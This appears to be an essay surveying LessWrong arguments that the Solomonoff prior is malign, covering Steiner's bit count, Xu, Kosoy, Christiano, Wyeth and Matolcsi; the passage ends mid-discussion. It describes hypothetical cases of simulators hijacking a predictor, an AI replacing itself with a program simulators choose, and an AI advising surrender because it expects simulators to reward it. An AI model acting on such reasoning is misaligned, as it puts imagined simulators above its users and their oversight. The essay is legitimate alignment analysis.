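# Charlie Steiner's "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

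## The universal prior and the argument that simulated agents could control it

Charlie Steiner posted *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* on 25 August 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum with much informal research on AI alignment. The essay discusses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, an idealised rule for predicting any sequence of data by weighing every possible computer program. Other writers had argued that this rule is malign, meaning that agents with their own goals, living in universes that some of the programs simulate, would steer its predictions on important decisions. Steiner doubted the argument, but when he tested it with a rough count of bits, the count supported it. He still considered the result mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a device that computes the universal prior and, in his view, practical systems do not inherit the problem.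 LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from June 2018 to April 2025, all variations on an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

### How the universal prior predicts

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised the method in the 1960s, according to Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introduction in dialogue form. It combines Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, with Bayesian updating, which shifts credence towards the hypotheses that fit the evidence. Simplicity here has an exact meaning. Fix a universal Turing machine U, a computer that can run any program, and write ℓ(p) for the length of program p in bits. The prior probability of a string of bits x is then

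M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p for which U(p) = x.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, and short programs dominate the sum. (By the usual convention, no program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.) The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is the string's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the common shortcut of weighting a hypothesis by two to the minus that length, instead of summing over all its programs.

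Prediction is a matter of conditioning on what has already appeared. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, takes an observer who has seen 0101 and wants the next bit. The observer looks up the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011 and normalises:

P(next bit is 0, given 0101) = M(01010) / (M(01010) + M(01011)).

For example, if the programs that print 01010 had a total weight of 2^(−12) and those that print 01011 had a total weight of 2^(−15), the chance that 0 comes after 0101 would be 8/9.

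No computer can carry out this calculation in full, since no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish and print something. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) lists this as one of two well-known problems with the framework. The other is that the prior depends on the choice of U, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The length of an interpreter for one language written in the other limits this difference, but with a 1,000-bit interpreter, a program's weight can still differ by a factor of 2^1000. The standard response, which Neth notes, is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but they may not have converged by the time someone has to make a decision.

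Running time does not enter the formula. A loop that runs 10^100 times can be a shorter program than one that runs some patternless sixty-digit number of times, because 10^100 is easier to write down, so it gets more weight despite taking far longer to run. The malignity argument depends on the fact that a program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years to produce a few bits without any reduction in its weight.

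### Why the shortest program might contain agents

Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post, which nostalgebraist quotes from in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Xu's October 2020 post became the standard exposition. It starts from a made-up programming language.

The language, called python^10, works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter or digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row, or the machine deletes it. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, because each letter of the command "print" must be typed ten times. But Python also has a command, exec, that runs text inside quotation marks as code. Typing each letter of exec ten times and putting an ordinary Python program in the quotation marks takes 66 characters. This version is only one character shorter, but the difference grows with every further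 letter of code, so for nearly any program of some length, the shortest version in python^10 is a Python program run through exec. Xu concludes that if python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would not have the feature, because they would all run through exec.

Suppose the task is to predict what a particular person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and read off the typing. Simulating the universe may well take the shortest program, since the universe's starting conditions are simpler than the Earth's, though the program also needs many bits to locate one keyboard. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours, and prints what they report. If their universe is simple enough, it could serve as exec.

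Universes with inhabitants may be common. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each tick depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Its few simple rules can produce very complex behaviour. Evolution also seems simple enough to occur under many different laws. Nearly all agents with preferences can use more resources and control, so over a long run they should come to hold a growing share of their universe. Xu calls such agents consequentialists. Those that try to control the universal prior's predictions can more plainly be called "simulators".

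A program that simulates a universe also needs an output channel, a rule for turning that universe into a string of bits. In the Game of Life, the rule might report whether a particular cell is alive every thousand ticks, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can work out their own physics, notice that a short program would generate it, and conclude that their actions affect the universal prior. They can then look for the simplest output channels, which carry the most weight. On Earth, a poor channel would be one that, starting in 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. Humans could control that string, but the rule is so long that it would carry almost no weight. In the Game of Life, a channel that reads a cell that was alive at the start would carry more.

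The inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot tell from inside it which rule reads it out, or whether any does, so they have to guess. Xu argues that they can write the same message to many plausible channels at once instead of settling on one. Because weight falls off exponentially with complexity, a few small regions might give them most of the influence they could ever have. Missing some channels also hurts them less than one might expect. If the channels they cover hold only a thousandth of the weight of all the channels that read their universe, they lose a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits.

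Timing is a further difficulty, because the simplest rule for reading a cell begins at the first tick, long before anyone is alive to control it. Xu relays Christiano's reply that the intended explanation has the same problem. A program that reproduces the feed of a camera on Earth must also specify where in the universe to look and when to begin, and it can't simply start at the first tick either. In any case, large starting times can be specified in few bits. Even if a channel reads the cell on every tick, which seems too fast for anyone to simulate the Earth between readings, the inhabitants could finish all the simulating first and broadcast the results afterwards.

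### Predicting well, then steering

The simulators can have influence only if they first predict correctly, because every observed bit eliminates the programs that got it wrong. They therefore write the true data until an important decision, and then write the continuation that suits them. In Xu's example, which he calls contrived, people ask the predictor which program they should write and run next, and the simulators answer with one that serves their own values, perhaps one that brings them into our universe.

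In this argument, the program specifies only a universe and an output channel. Beings who evolved in that universe come up with the plan to predict accurately for a million bits and then manipulate the predictions, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. If the switch to manipulation were written into the code, the program would be longer than one that kept predicting accurately, and would get less weight in the prior.

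A better objection is that, with enough data, Solomonoff's method is mathematically guaranteed to predict as well as the best program in any world that a computer could generate, so the simulators cannot skew its predictions for long. One reviewer of Xu's post argued from this that agents among the hypotheses cannot, in general, take over, but added that the guarantee does not hold when the world contains the predictor itself or responds to its output. Someone replied that the simulators could also wait for decisions where feedback never arrives or arrives too late to repair the damage. I think this reply matters because, although it limits the danger to rare, high-stakes uses, the argument was about those uses from the start.

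Xu thinks rival civilisations would not cancel each other out. The prior's weight drops so steeply with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given version of it. Civilisations with different values will also often care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally powerful civilisations could each try to influence the prior with a probability of 1 in 100 and get, on average, a hundredth of the gains. Simulating other universes in enough detail takes a lot of resources, but a civilisation only has to do it once and can use the results in many places. Xu concedes that the amount of resources needed is an open empirical question.

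### Aiming at particular users of the prior

The simulators need to predict well only where somebody uses the universal prior to make a decision that matters to the simulators. No method can beat the prior across all possible strings, but the simulators don't have to, because they can give up accuracy everywhere else.

The dependence on U helps the simulators. In the passage nostalgebraist quotes, Christiano has them look for spots where someone is using a version of the prior that favours the simulators' universe, "because those are the places where we have the most leverage". They then pick among those spots at random, in proportion to importance, and write what an observer there would see. A civilisation that spreads itself evenly over N strings gives each a share of 1/N, which adds log₂ N bits to each string's description. Excluding the strings it has no interest in makes N smaller, and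 each halving of N removes one bit.

Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a favourable version of the prior. Ignoring the rest gives the simulators an advantage in these universes of a factor of between a million and a billion, or about 20 to 30 bits. This advantage is called the anthropic update. If one decision in a thousand is important, focusing on those adds roughly 10 more bits.

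### Xu's byte count and the objection to it

Xu estimates that a program needs about 16 bytes to produce simulators, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest figure because simulators can concentrate on the languages that favour them. He then adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square of cells, and at most 2 for the rule that reads out a cell.

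The estimate for the starting pattern has the weakest support. Xu notes that a ten-cell pattern can grow forever and that a twelve-cell pattern copies itself in a variant of the game, but neither pattern is close to intelligent life, and he says he is no expert. Even so, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of sixty and still fall inside his range.

Xu contrasts this with the data the predictor conditions on when making an important decision. Those data imply that observers exist, that they have discovered the universal prior and are using a particular version of it, and that the decision is important. Xu puts this information at a megabyte or more, though he admits some confusion about the order of the reasoning. Any program that survives the conditioning would then be at least a million bytes (about eight million bits) long. The simulators' physics would take up at most a thousand of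 those bytes, leaving nearly the whole length for details that make the simulators care about this decision in particular. He concludes that they quite likely control a non-trivial fraction of the prior in such cases. He presents this as closer to an existence claim than a general one, since a single universe of interested agents is enough if it is simple relative to other programs that predict equally well.

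A commenter on the post objected that this compares the simulators with the raw data when it should compare them with the true explanation of the data, a program that specifies our universe and where in it to look. In an orderly universe, that program is much shorter than the data. The commenter did grant that the simulators have one advantage. The importance of a decision helps them find the relevant data without extra bits, while the true explanation needs extra bits for a rule that locates the data.

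Xu replied that the megabyte was already the description length of the data, after the best possible compression. He also doubted that it made sense to speak of simulators competing with the true explanation, any more than of the exec version of "Hello, world!" competing with the direct one. This clarifies the units but does not settle the question. If the data have a description length of a megabyte, every program that reproduces them is at least a megabyte long, including the simulators'. Sixteen bytes specify the simulators' universe, but more are needed to select this string from all the others they might have written, and on Xu's own figures the targeting of versions and decisions saves only 30 to 40 bits. The answer depends on whether that selection takes more or fewer bits than locating the observer directly in a simulation of our own universe, and Xu's figures do not include the bits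 needed to locate the observer.

Xu wrote that the universal prior's malignity might not be relevant in the real world because the prior is so difficult to compute, although he added that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks. Another reviewer of his post doubted that the argument held up even in theory, and asked him to at least try to estimate how many universes could do the manipulating and how many users of the prior there were to manipulate. Steiner's post attempts such an estimate and measures both explanations in the same units.

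## Steiner's count of the bits on each side

Steiner's initial intuition was that the universal prior isn't especially malign, because of what he called a sort of pigeonhole problem. He thought that, for any choice of universal Turing machine, the complicated universes to be influenced would greatly outnumber the simple universes whose inhabitants could steer the prior. The reviewer who asked for numerical estimates under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* used the same pigeonhole image. To check his intuition, Steiner compared the lengths of two programs that both reproduce everything a single observer has seen. One program, of a kind he calls Team Physics, simulates our universe and finds the observer in it. The other, of a kind he calls Team Manipulation, simulates a different universe whose inhabitants deliberately write out the observer's data.

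### Finding one observer in our universe

A person who lives for 80 years and receives 10^7 bits of sensory signals per second accumulates about 10^16 bits of data. An explanation of that data has to be shorter than the data to be useful, since a program can always contain the data and print it. This rules out describing the Earth directly, because the Earth has about 10^51 electrons and writing down their state would take about 10^51 bits. Steiner thinks it may take less than one bit per electron, because so many electrons sit in crystals and have correlated states, but the total would still be far more than 10^16.

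Simulating the whole universe can take a far shorter program, as Xu had argued, but the program then has to find the observer. Steiner supposes for simplicity that the observer is a computer with a simple architecture and complicated memories. The program doesn't need to contain the memories. It describes the architecture and gives a code that says which of the universe's many computers of that type to read, much as a short shelf mark retrieves a long book. The length of the code depends on how many such computers there are, whatever they remember. The total is

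Team Physics = U + A + L,

where U is the number of bits for our universe, A the number for the observer's architecture and the rule for reading observations out of it, and L the length of the locating code.

Steiner guesses that U is a few hundred bits and that A is under a few thousand for a simple computer, or about 10^8 for a human, based on the functional part of human DNA. He expects L to be much larger than either, because he counts observers in every branch of a quantum universe. On this view, every outcome of a random quantum event happens in some branch, so each second in which a Geiger counter may or may not click doubles the number of versions of the person listening to it. The code that picks out one version grows by a bit each second and reaches 10^8 bits after a few years. People without Geiger counters branch too, because the human eye can respond to single photons.

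### Finding the same observer among the simulators' targets

The other program simulates a universe with unlimited computing power and a natural coordinate system that its inhabitants find obvious. The coordinates matter because the inhabitants have to guess where the program will read. Steiner calls the likely places Schelling points, a term from game theory for choices that people converge on without communicating because they stand out. When the inhabitants find someone about to use the universal prior for a decision they want to influence, they write three things at the Schelling points: a unique "start reading" code, the string that this person will condition on, and the continuation they want. The program looks for the code and prints what follows it. Its length is

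Team Manipulation = V + R + S,

where V is the number of bits for the simulators' universe, R the number for finding the Schelling points and reading data there, and S the length of the "start reading" code.

S serves the same purpose as L. If the simulators have written a million different strings, specifying one of them takes about 20 bits. Steiner splits S into the bits that pick out our universe (roughly U) and the bits that pick out one observer among everyone in our universe who uses the universal prior (Q). So S = U + Q, give or take a constant that depends on what happens in other universes.

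### One user of the oracle, or everybody

U appears on both sides and cancels, so the simulators have the shorter program when

V + R + Q < A + L.

Steiner judges that the two universes are about equally complex and that the readout rules differ only a little, in the simulators' favour, so the comparison depends mainly on Q and L. He reasons from the position of someone who has stumbled on a Solomonoff oracle, a device that returns the prior's exact predictions. The table uses round numbers for this case: 300 bits each for U and V, 3,000 each for A and R, and a billion for L, equivalent to about thirty years of one random bit per second. The figures for U, V and A follow Steiner's ranges, while those for R and L are only illustrations.

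| Who uses an oracle | Team Physics (bits) | Team Manipulation (bits) | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observer in the whole universe | 1,000,003,300 | 3,600 | Manipulation, by 999,999,700 |
| Every similar observer | 1,000,003,300 | 1,000,003,600 | Physics, by 300 |
| Every human, with A = 10^8 | 1,100,000,300 | 1,000,003,600 | Manipulation, by 99,996,700 |

With a single user, Q is zero, because the simulators have only one target in our universe and can identify it just by specifying the universe. Team Physics still has to find this observer among all the similar ones. Steiner concludes that the simulators will manipulate that one use of the oracle.

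If every similar observer uses an oracle, Q equals L, and the simulators' explanation is longer by the bits needed to specify their own universe. Those 300 bits make the physical explanation about 10^90 times as probable, even though they are few beside a billion. Steiner therefore calls this use of the oracle probably safe, except for someone unusual, such as the first person in the universe to find an oracle and make a crucial decision with it. The simulators would care more about that decision and could give it a short code. He adds that the danger is greater for people who haven't seen these arguments and will predictably trust the oracle.

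The third row, which Steiner doesn't work out, adds his figure for human DNA to the case he considers safe, and the result reverses. Team Physics needs 10^8 bits to describe what a human is. The simulators don't, because they find oracle users by watching what they do, whatever they are made of. They would need comparable extra bits only if beings with an enormous variety of other genomes also used oracles, because the codes would then have to distinguish humans from all of them. Team Physics might need far fewer than 10^8 bits, though, because a code that picks out a branch of the universe already settles which genomes evolved there. So the safe case holds for the simple computer that Steiner assumed, but for a human it depends on whether the DNA figure belongs in the sum. Steiner gave his post about 85% confidence. His main reservation, about the same part of the count, is that there might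 be clever ways, hard to think of, to write the laws of physics around the observer, which would help Team Physics.

### Objections to the estimates

A commenter on Steiner's post doubted that the simulators' universe could be nearly as simple as ours. The commenter argued that a universe needs more bits to give its inhabitants more computing power, and that enough power to simulate universes like ours would take more than 10^(10^62) bits. Steiner replied with a short program that runs all programs. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so a few lines of code can perform unlimited computation.

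The commenter answered that the power also has to be accessible. Running everything in this way is extremely slow, and the simulators must finish their work before the program reads the place where they write. The exchange ended without settling how much computation can come before a readout point that is still simple to describe. A partial answer is that huge round numbers are short to write, so a rule that starts reading at a very late tick need not be long. A rule that scans for a code from the beginning has a different problem, because the code might turn up by accident. Among 10^100 random bits, a code needs more than about 332 bits to be rare. That length is manageable, but simulating every quantum branch of a universe could take so long that even the logarithm of the waiting time, and therefore the code, would be enormous. So with a scanning rule, the simulators need a location that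 stays quiet or orderly until they take control of it.

The same commenter thought that Steiner had made L far too large. The observable universe contains about 10^185 Planck volumes, the smallest units of space that physicists usually consider, and is about 10^62 Planck intervals old. Specifying one place and one moment therefore takes only about 820 bits, far fewer than the 10^8 bits for a human's architecture. Steiner agreed that this would be right in a classical universe, but in a quantum universe the program must also specify the branch.

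This reply creates a difficulty for his first case. The simulators see all the branches too, and each version of the observer has a different history of random events, so each needs a different string. Q is near zero only if one person uses an oracle in one branch and nobody uses one in any other. If every branch has its own first discoverer, Q is almost as large as L. About a hundred billion people have ever lived, so being the only user among them shortens the simulators' code by about 37 bits. Singling out one point in the space and time of the observable universe would save at most 820 bits. These savings are of the same order as V, so for a simple computer the exception for uniquely important users may or may not hold.

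Counting programs leads to the same conclusion. There are fewer than 2^3,601 programs of 3,600 bits or less, so they cannot reproduce the data of more observers than that, but a billion random bits give 2^1,000,000,000 versions of a single person. Steiner's original pigeonhole intuition therefore deserves more weight than he ended up giving it, at least when oracles are common across branches. The comparison then depends mostly on whether the observer takes more bits to describe than the simulators' universe and its readout rule.

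### Simulating someone who has an oracle

The count assumes that the simulators can find out what an oracle's user will ask, which at first seems impossible. The oracle takes account of every program, including the one that runs the simulators' universe, so a full simulation of someone using it would contain the simulators, who would be simulating the user, and so on without end. Steiner also describes the problem in terms of the users, who would need enough computing power to simulate their own universe many times over.

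Steiner's solution is for the simulators to stop just before anyone uses the oracle, because a universe that contains one is computable until then. They run the universe up to that point, read off the string that the user is about to condition on, and write that string and their preferred continuation in their own universe. If theirs is the shortest program that fits the data, they control the oracle's answer, so they know what it was and can continue to the next query. If they don't control it, they can simulate what follows each possible answer. A three-bit answer gives eight possible futures and makes the "start reading" code three bits longer. These bits add up quickly, but the oracle's output is effectively random to an ordinary program, so Team Physics needs the same number of extra bits.

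Steiner adds that the users may not need a true oracle. If their universe has a lot of computing power, they could pause everything else and run an approximation large enough to include the simulators' program.

Two years later, nostalgebraist raised the problem again in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. If the universes that the simulators search contain real oracles, no ordinary program can simulate those universes. If the universes are computable, nobody in them uses the universal prior, only something that resembles it, and it isn't clear that the simulators can influence that. Steiner's early stop solves the first problem for a single query. On the second problem, nostalgebraist makes two arguments.

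One problem is speed. Suppose people in a computable universe use an approximation that runs many programs, including the simulators' own. The simulators' universe then contains a simulation of those people running the simulators' program. That program contains another simulation, and so on. Each level is slower than the one above it, because it also has to run irrelevant galaxies and other programs. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the people read the simulators' output, the simulators have long since written it and can't change it. Stopping early seems to help here too, because the simulators need only the string for the first query, which exists before the approximation starts to run. They can then insert each possible answer and watch the consequences, as long as nobody repeats the procedure.

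The other argument is that people who have to wait for answers will prefer a method that favours fast programs, which will give little weight to a program that simulates whole galaxies before it prints a bit. The simulators could therefore influence the universal prior, but nobody they can simulate would use it, and they couldn't influence the methods that people do use. Early stopping doesn't solve this problem. The argument doesn't apply to someone with an oracle, for whom running time doesn't matter, and Steiner accepts that without such a device the simulators have no real interest in us.

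According to nostalgebraist, both arguments depend on whether someone can understand a search well enough to steer it without being able to carry it out. One commenter thought this happens all the time, and gave the example of an expert, one of ten advising a government, who can guess which signals the government trusts and exploit them without building a copy of the government. Another pointed out that the other nine experts can do the same. The first replied that this makes it an ordinary game, which the best player wins.

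Approximation may also change the result completely, even when the errors are small. Nostalgebraist gives the analogy of a simplified theory of flight, which could leave out the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing and get the forces badly wrong. The simulators' approximation of the prior contains programs with their own, coarser approximations, and nobody has shown what result this series produces. The commenter's counterexample was a chess program, which can play well even if it treats moves deep in its search as random.

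The commenter also mentioned reflective oracles, devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. They avoid contradiction by answering at random, with probabilities that remain correct after everyone has reacted to them. Someone else objected that such a device might convey no information. If the simulators look up what they will write and then do the opposite, the only consistent answer is a coin toss. If they do whatever the device predicts, many answers are consistent and nothing determines which one they get. The commenter replied that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the device still conveys 99 bits. The objector conceded that predictions can be informative in such loops, but thought further progress would need a proper mathematical model.

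### What a manipulating universe would have to be like

Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), reaches nearly the same comparison as the corrected count. He calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and the user's universe Predictoria, and asks whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to specify than a pointer to one predictor in Predictoria. The simulators can skip most of the pointer's bits because they care only about decision-makers. Solomonoff's method also allows for data from anywhere else, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust.

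Wyeth isn't sure which number is larger, but he doesn't think the pointer can take many more bits than Adversaria's physics. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so anyone who has its laws can describe intelligence with few additional bits, and that description makes it easy to point to a predictor. If he is right, Team Physics can find a human without using 10^8 bits on DNA, and the large lead in the table's third row disappears.

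A reply by Wei Dai, which Wyeth quotes, reduces the number of bits needed to specify the simulators' universe. In his scenario, both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Each program then consists of the laws, one set of starting conditions and a pointer, either to the real planet or to a simulation of it, and the two may be about equally long. Dai also has Adversaria run a trillion simulations at once, which he thinks would let them outweigh the original. Wyeth denies that this gives a trillion times the weight of a single simulation. A pointer to one of a trillion copies needs about 40 extra bits, which cancels the advantage.

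Steiner lists many requirements for Adversaria. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there, because if the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it would be shorter to point to the predictor directly. Evolution probably has to be fairly quick, since a pointer to a very late time may be complicated, a problem he credits to Abram Demski. The inhabitants must have plenty of computing power and care a great deal about influencing universes they can never reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations trying to do the same, even though none of them has an oracle to predict the others. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria at least roughly.

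Even if both universes meet these conditions, Wyeth thinks Adversaria starts with no great advantage and loses probability over time. The simulators intervene only at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. There are only so many short descriptions, so such moments must become rarer, and each one that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis. The decline could take many years, because the description length of the current moment grows very slowly, and the predictor might keep giving weight to possible interference around important decisions throughout. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

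## Whether an AI could be swayed merely by reasoning about simulators

Steiner's first reason for not worrying is that nobody has a Solomonoff oracle. No computer on Earth runs the program that contains the simulators, so nobody makes decisions based on what they write.

An AI might think about the simulators without running their program, as people on LessWrong already do. Steiner doubts that this would get far, even in theory, because the AI would have to run their program, and all the other programs about as short and slow, to find out how the simulators would change a prediction. His view that the malign prior is not a big deal depends heavily on this claim, because the lack of an oracle only rules out influence that somebody has to compute in full.

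### Guessing what the simulators want

A commenter asked Steiner why an AI built to expect simple things couldn't work out what the inhabitants of simple universes would probably do. Steiner replied that simple laws don't produce creatures with simple desires, and gave humans as an example. He thought it would be even harder to work out which answer from the oracle would bring about what the simulators wanted, because most answers are strings of bits with unclear long-term effects.

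He then thought of a possible exception. If he built a bomb that could destroy the universe and wired it to explode when the oracle output 1, he could perhaps expect the simulators to write 0. But they might be competing with other universes, find the explosion funny, or have little to gain from ours.

I think this exception covers more than Steiner suggests. People would consult a powerful predictor about wars, treaties or which AI to put in charge, and each answer would have a fairly clear result, no harder to see than with the bomb. It would still be difficult to know which result the simulators prefer.

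Another commenter described a version of the problem without an oracle. A very capable AI works out how all the mathematically possible universes fit together. It concludes that most observers in our position live in simulations, and that the simulators will make a googolplex of people happy or miserable depending on what we do. The commenter gave three reasons not to worry. First, there is no uniquely correct way to weight the universes, just as there is no uniquely correct choice of universal Turing machine. Second, even a superintelligent AI could not discover what the simulators wanted. Third, the AI would hopefully refuse on principle to give in to threats, and so would never try to find out whether it was in a simulation.

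Steiner basically agreed. He thought that people could act in ways that gave the simulators no incentive to manipulate them, and that we perhaps shouldn't give the other universes any weight, though he was unsure about both.

The lack of an agreed weighting of universes gives an AI little protection, since it needs some weighting to predict anything. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argued that civilisations could exploit a prior that overrates their universes by even a few orders of magnitude. Wyeth answered that these civilisations would face most of the obstacles he had listed for the universal prior.

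### Kosoy's story of the Holy One

The strongest argument against Steiner's position predates his post. It comes from a review of Xu's essay by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematical researcher in AI alignment. Xu had attributed the danger partly to the strangeness of reasoning with the universal prior, but Kosoy thinks the danger is much more general. An AI in the real world can't simulate whole universes, so it would have to reason about them approximately, as scientists do. Solomonoff's method doesn't need to approximate because it assumes unlimited computing power, which makes the problem look peculiar to that method. Kosoy made the argument through a story and left a formal analysis for later.

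Seven wizards spend thirty years on a spell that summons the Holy One, a being of godlike intelligence, to repair a weakness in the fabric of their world. She wakes with no memories, but she has language, can reason and strongly wants to help whoever summoned her. She soon understands the world's physics better than its scholars do, and the repair looks easy to her. But she still puzzles over why she is the Holy One and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea.

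She wants a theory that explains her own observations, which depend on who she is as well as on the laws of nature. So she develops what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. She can't predict any one universe in detail, but she can estimate some statistics. She finds that many civilisations would have reason to simulate a world like hers from the Holy One's point of view, and to store the simulation somewhere easy to describe. That explains why she is the Holy One, which would be an accident if physics were the only explanation. She concludes that the simulators are her true summoners and sets out to do what they want.

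No one in the story runs a Solomonoff oracle, and Kosoy says the reasoning needs only a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to figure out some metacosmology, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's actions and observations. She calls agents with such hypotheses Cartesian because they treat themselves as separate from the world. She considers it very dangerous to rely on an AI being too weak for metacosmology, since that protection disappears as AI improves.

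One reader found the Holy One's behaviour unlike human reasoning, because people trust what is in front of them over abstruse hypotheticals. The reader said that no metacosmological argument would persuade them to stab a family member. Kosoy answered that people already cut each other open with scalpels when they believe it will help. The reader also could not imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument. Kosoy said this was because nobody yet knows any metacosmology, and that it would be far more convincing if it explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain.

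The reader then asked why an AI would accept a conclusion that Kosoy, an intelligent reasoner herself, did not. Kosoy replied that the argument depends on who is considering it. Simulators have a reason to target the Holy One but little reason to target a milkmaid, so the two can see the same world and reach different conclusions.

Her reply explains how a human and an AI could disagree, but it doesn't show that the AI would become nearly certain. The story stipulates what the Holy One discovers. A real system would reach a comparable result only if the simulators' hypothesis had a large advantage in simplicity and the AI could recognise that advantage without running the hypothesis.

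### Bridge rules

Kosoy traces the advantage to bridge rules, the parts of a hypothesis that link a model of the world to one observer's data. She explains them in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). A theory of physics may fit in a few equations, but they describe quantum fields, not what a particular camera will record when it turns two degrees to the right. A Cartesian agent has to include the translation from fields to camera data in its hypothesis, and that translation is far more complicated than the physics. In Steiner's sum, most of this complexity appears as the observer's architecture and the code that locates the observer.

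The simulators can make the translation shorter by writing their simulation of the AI's observations into something that is simple to describe in their own physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. If this makes their hypothesis 100 bits shorter, it becomes 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely relative to the ordinary one, and the AI would be practically certain that it was in a simulation. The simulators could then predict wonderful results if the AI replaced itself with a program of their choosing and terrible ones if it didn't, and the AI would already have replaced itself by the time the prediction failed.

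Kosoy gives a simpler example of what goes wrong with Cartesian hypotheses. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI considers a theory in which physics works normally until all its pixels are black, at which point a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because nothing in nature singles out that camera. But "all pixels black" is one of the simplest events for a Cartesian agent to describe, so the theory needs only a few more bits than ordinary physics.

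This also persuaded Wyeth to take the malign prior more seriously. He had thought that if the universal prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should believe it too, and nobody was being attacked. He later realized that Solomonoff's method doesn't account for the fact that any predictor must run on a computer inside the universe it predicts. The method therefore treats something unsurprising as a surprising coincidence. Wyeth compares this to a dualist who thinks it so unlikely that he would be a thinking being rather than a rock that he infers a thinking creator.

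Kosoy's remedy is to remove the bridge rules. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) presents a theory in which each hypothesis describes the universe from outside, with no privileged observer. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations that universe runs. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places where the universe runs it, and compares the inputs there with what it has observed. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. This lets the agent do reasonably well in a world too complicated for it to model exactly, as long as the set contains the true distribution.

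Without bridge rules, the simulation hypothesis loses its advantage. It would have to explain something about the laws of physics that the ordinary hypothesis does not, and Kosoy asks what that could be. She also conjectures that two agents that reason without bridge rules in the same universe would eventually agree, so an AI could not conclude that it was in a simulation while its users, with the same evidence, had good reason to think otherwise. She had neither a proof nor an exact statement of the theorem.

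Christiano accepted that removing bridge rules would take away one of the simulators' advantages, but not that it would solve the problem. Kosoy hoped that an AI could deal with the remaining simulation hypotheses by stopping to ask a human whenever reasonably likely hypotheses disagreed. Christiano pointed out that this fails if the malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, because the AI would then ignore the true one. The true and malign hypotheses would have to be within about 30 bits of each other, and he did not think that removing bridge rules was enough to guarantee that.

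Kosoy also says that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism on their own, as one hypothesis among many. This could reduce the problem, but in her view such a hypothesis would itself be an agent with its own goals and could cause a different kind of misalignment.

### Christiano's doubts about realistic cases

Christiano, who made the original argument, agreed in the same discussion that the universal prior's malignity is "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". The danger arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, and he thinks developers have other reasons to avoid this. A predictor that finds and runs a program much more intelligent than itself is using its computing power badly, because it could have used the same resources to be that intelligent. Deleting the malign programs would make the predictor safer but even less capable.

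Kosoy replied that the predictor doesn't have to run the attacker. It can use metacosmology to infer what the attacker would do, without necessarily wasting anything. Christiano agreed that this was better, but it still seemed to him a roundabout way to learn about the world. He thought a good predictor should learn directly what those agents have learned, rather than reason about how they reason. Kosoy countered that reasoning about simulators would surely be rational if the AI had real evidence of a simulation, for example if a constant of nature had exactly the value that simulators would prefer.

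Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had written that a creature that used mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior could have similar problems, even in a universe without oracles. So he and Kosoy agree, against Steiner, that an AI doesn't have to run the simulators' program to be influenced by them. They disagree about whether a well-designed AI would have any use for reasoning about simulators. Christiano's reassurance depends on good design, while Steiner's would hold even for a badly designed AI, provided that nobody can guess what the simulators want.

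### Matolcsi's version without the universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, barely mentions description lengths. He imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and humanity asks the AI how likely humanity's president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in.

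By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war and the president would be pleased. But the AI reasons that simulating only itself and its observations takes little compute, so for each real AI facing such a decision there may be millions of simulated ones. A natural purpose for these simulations is to influence real AIs that reason this way. The AI estimates that the aliens' values are more common among possible simulators than humanity's. It therefore expects the simulators to show it an approving president if humanity gives in and a disapproving one if humanity fights, so it advises giving in.

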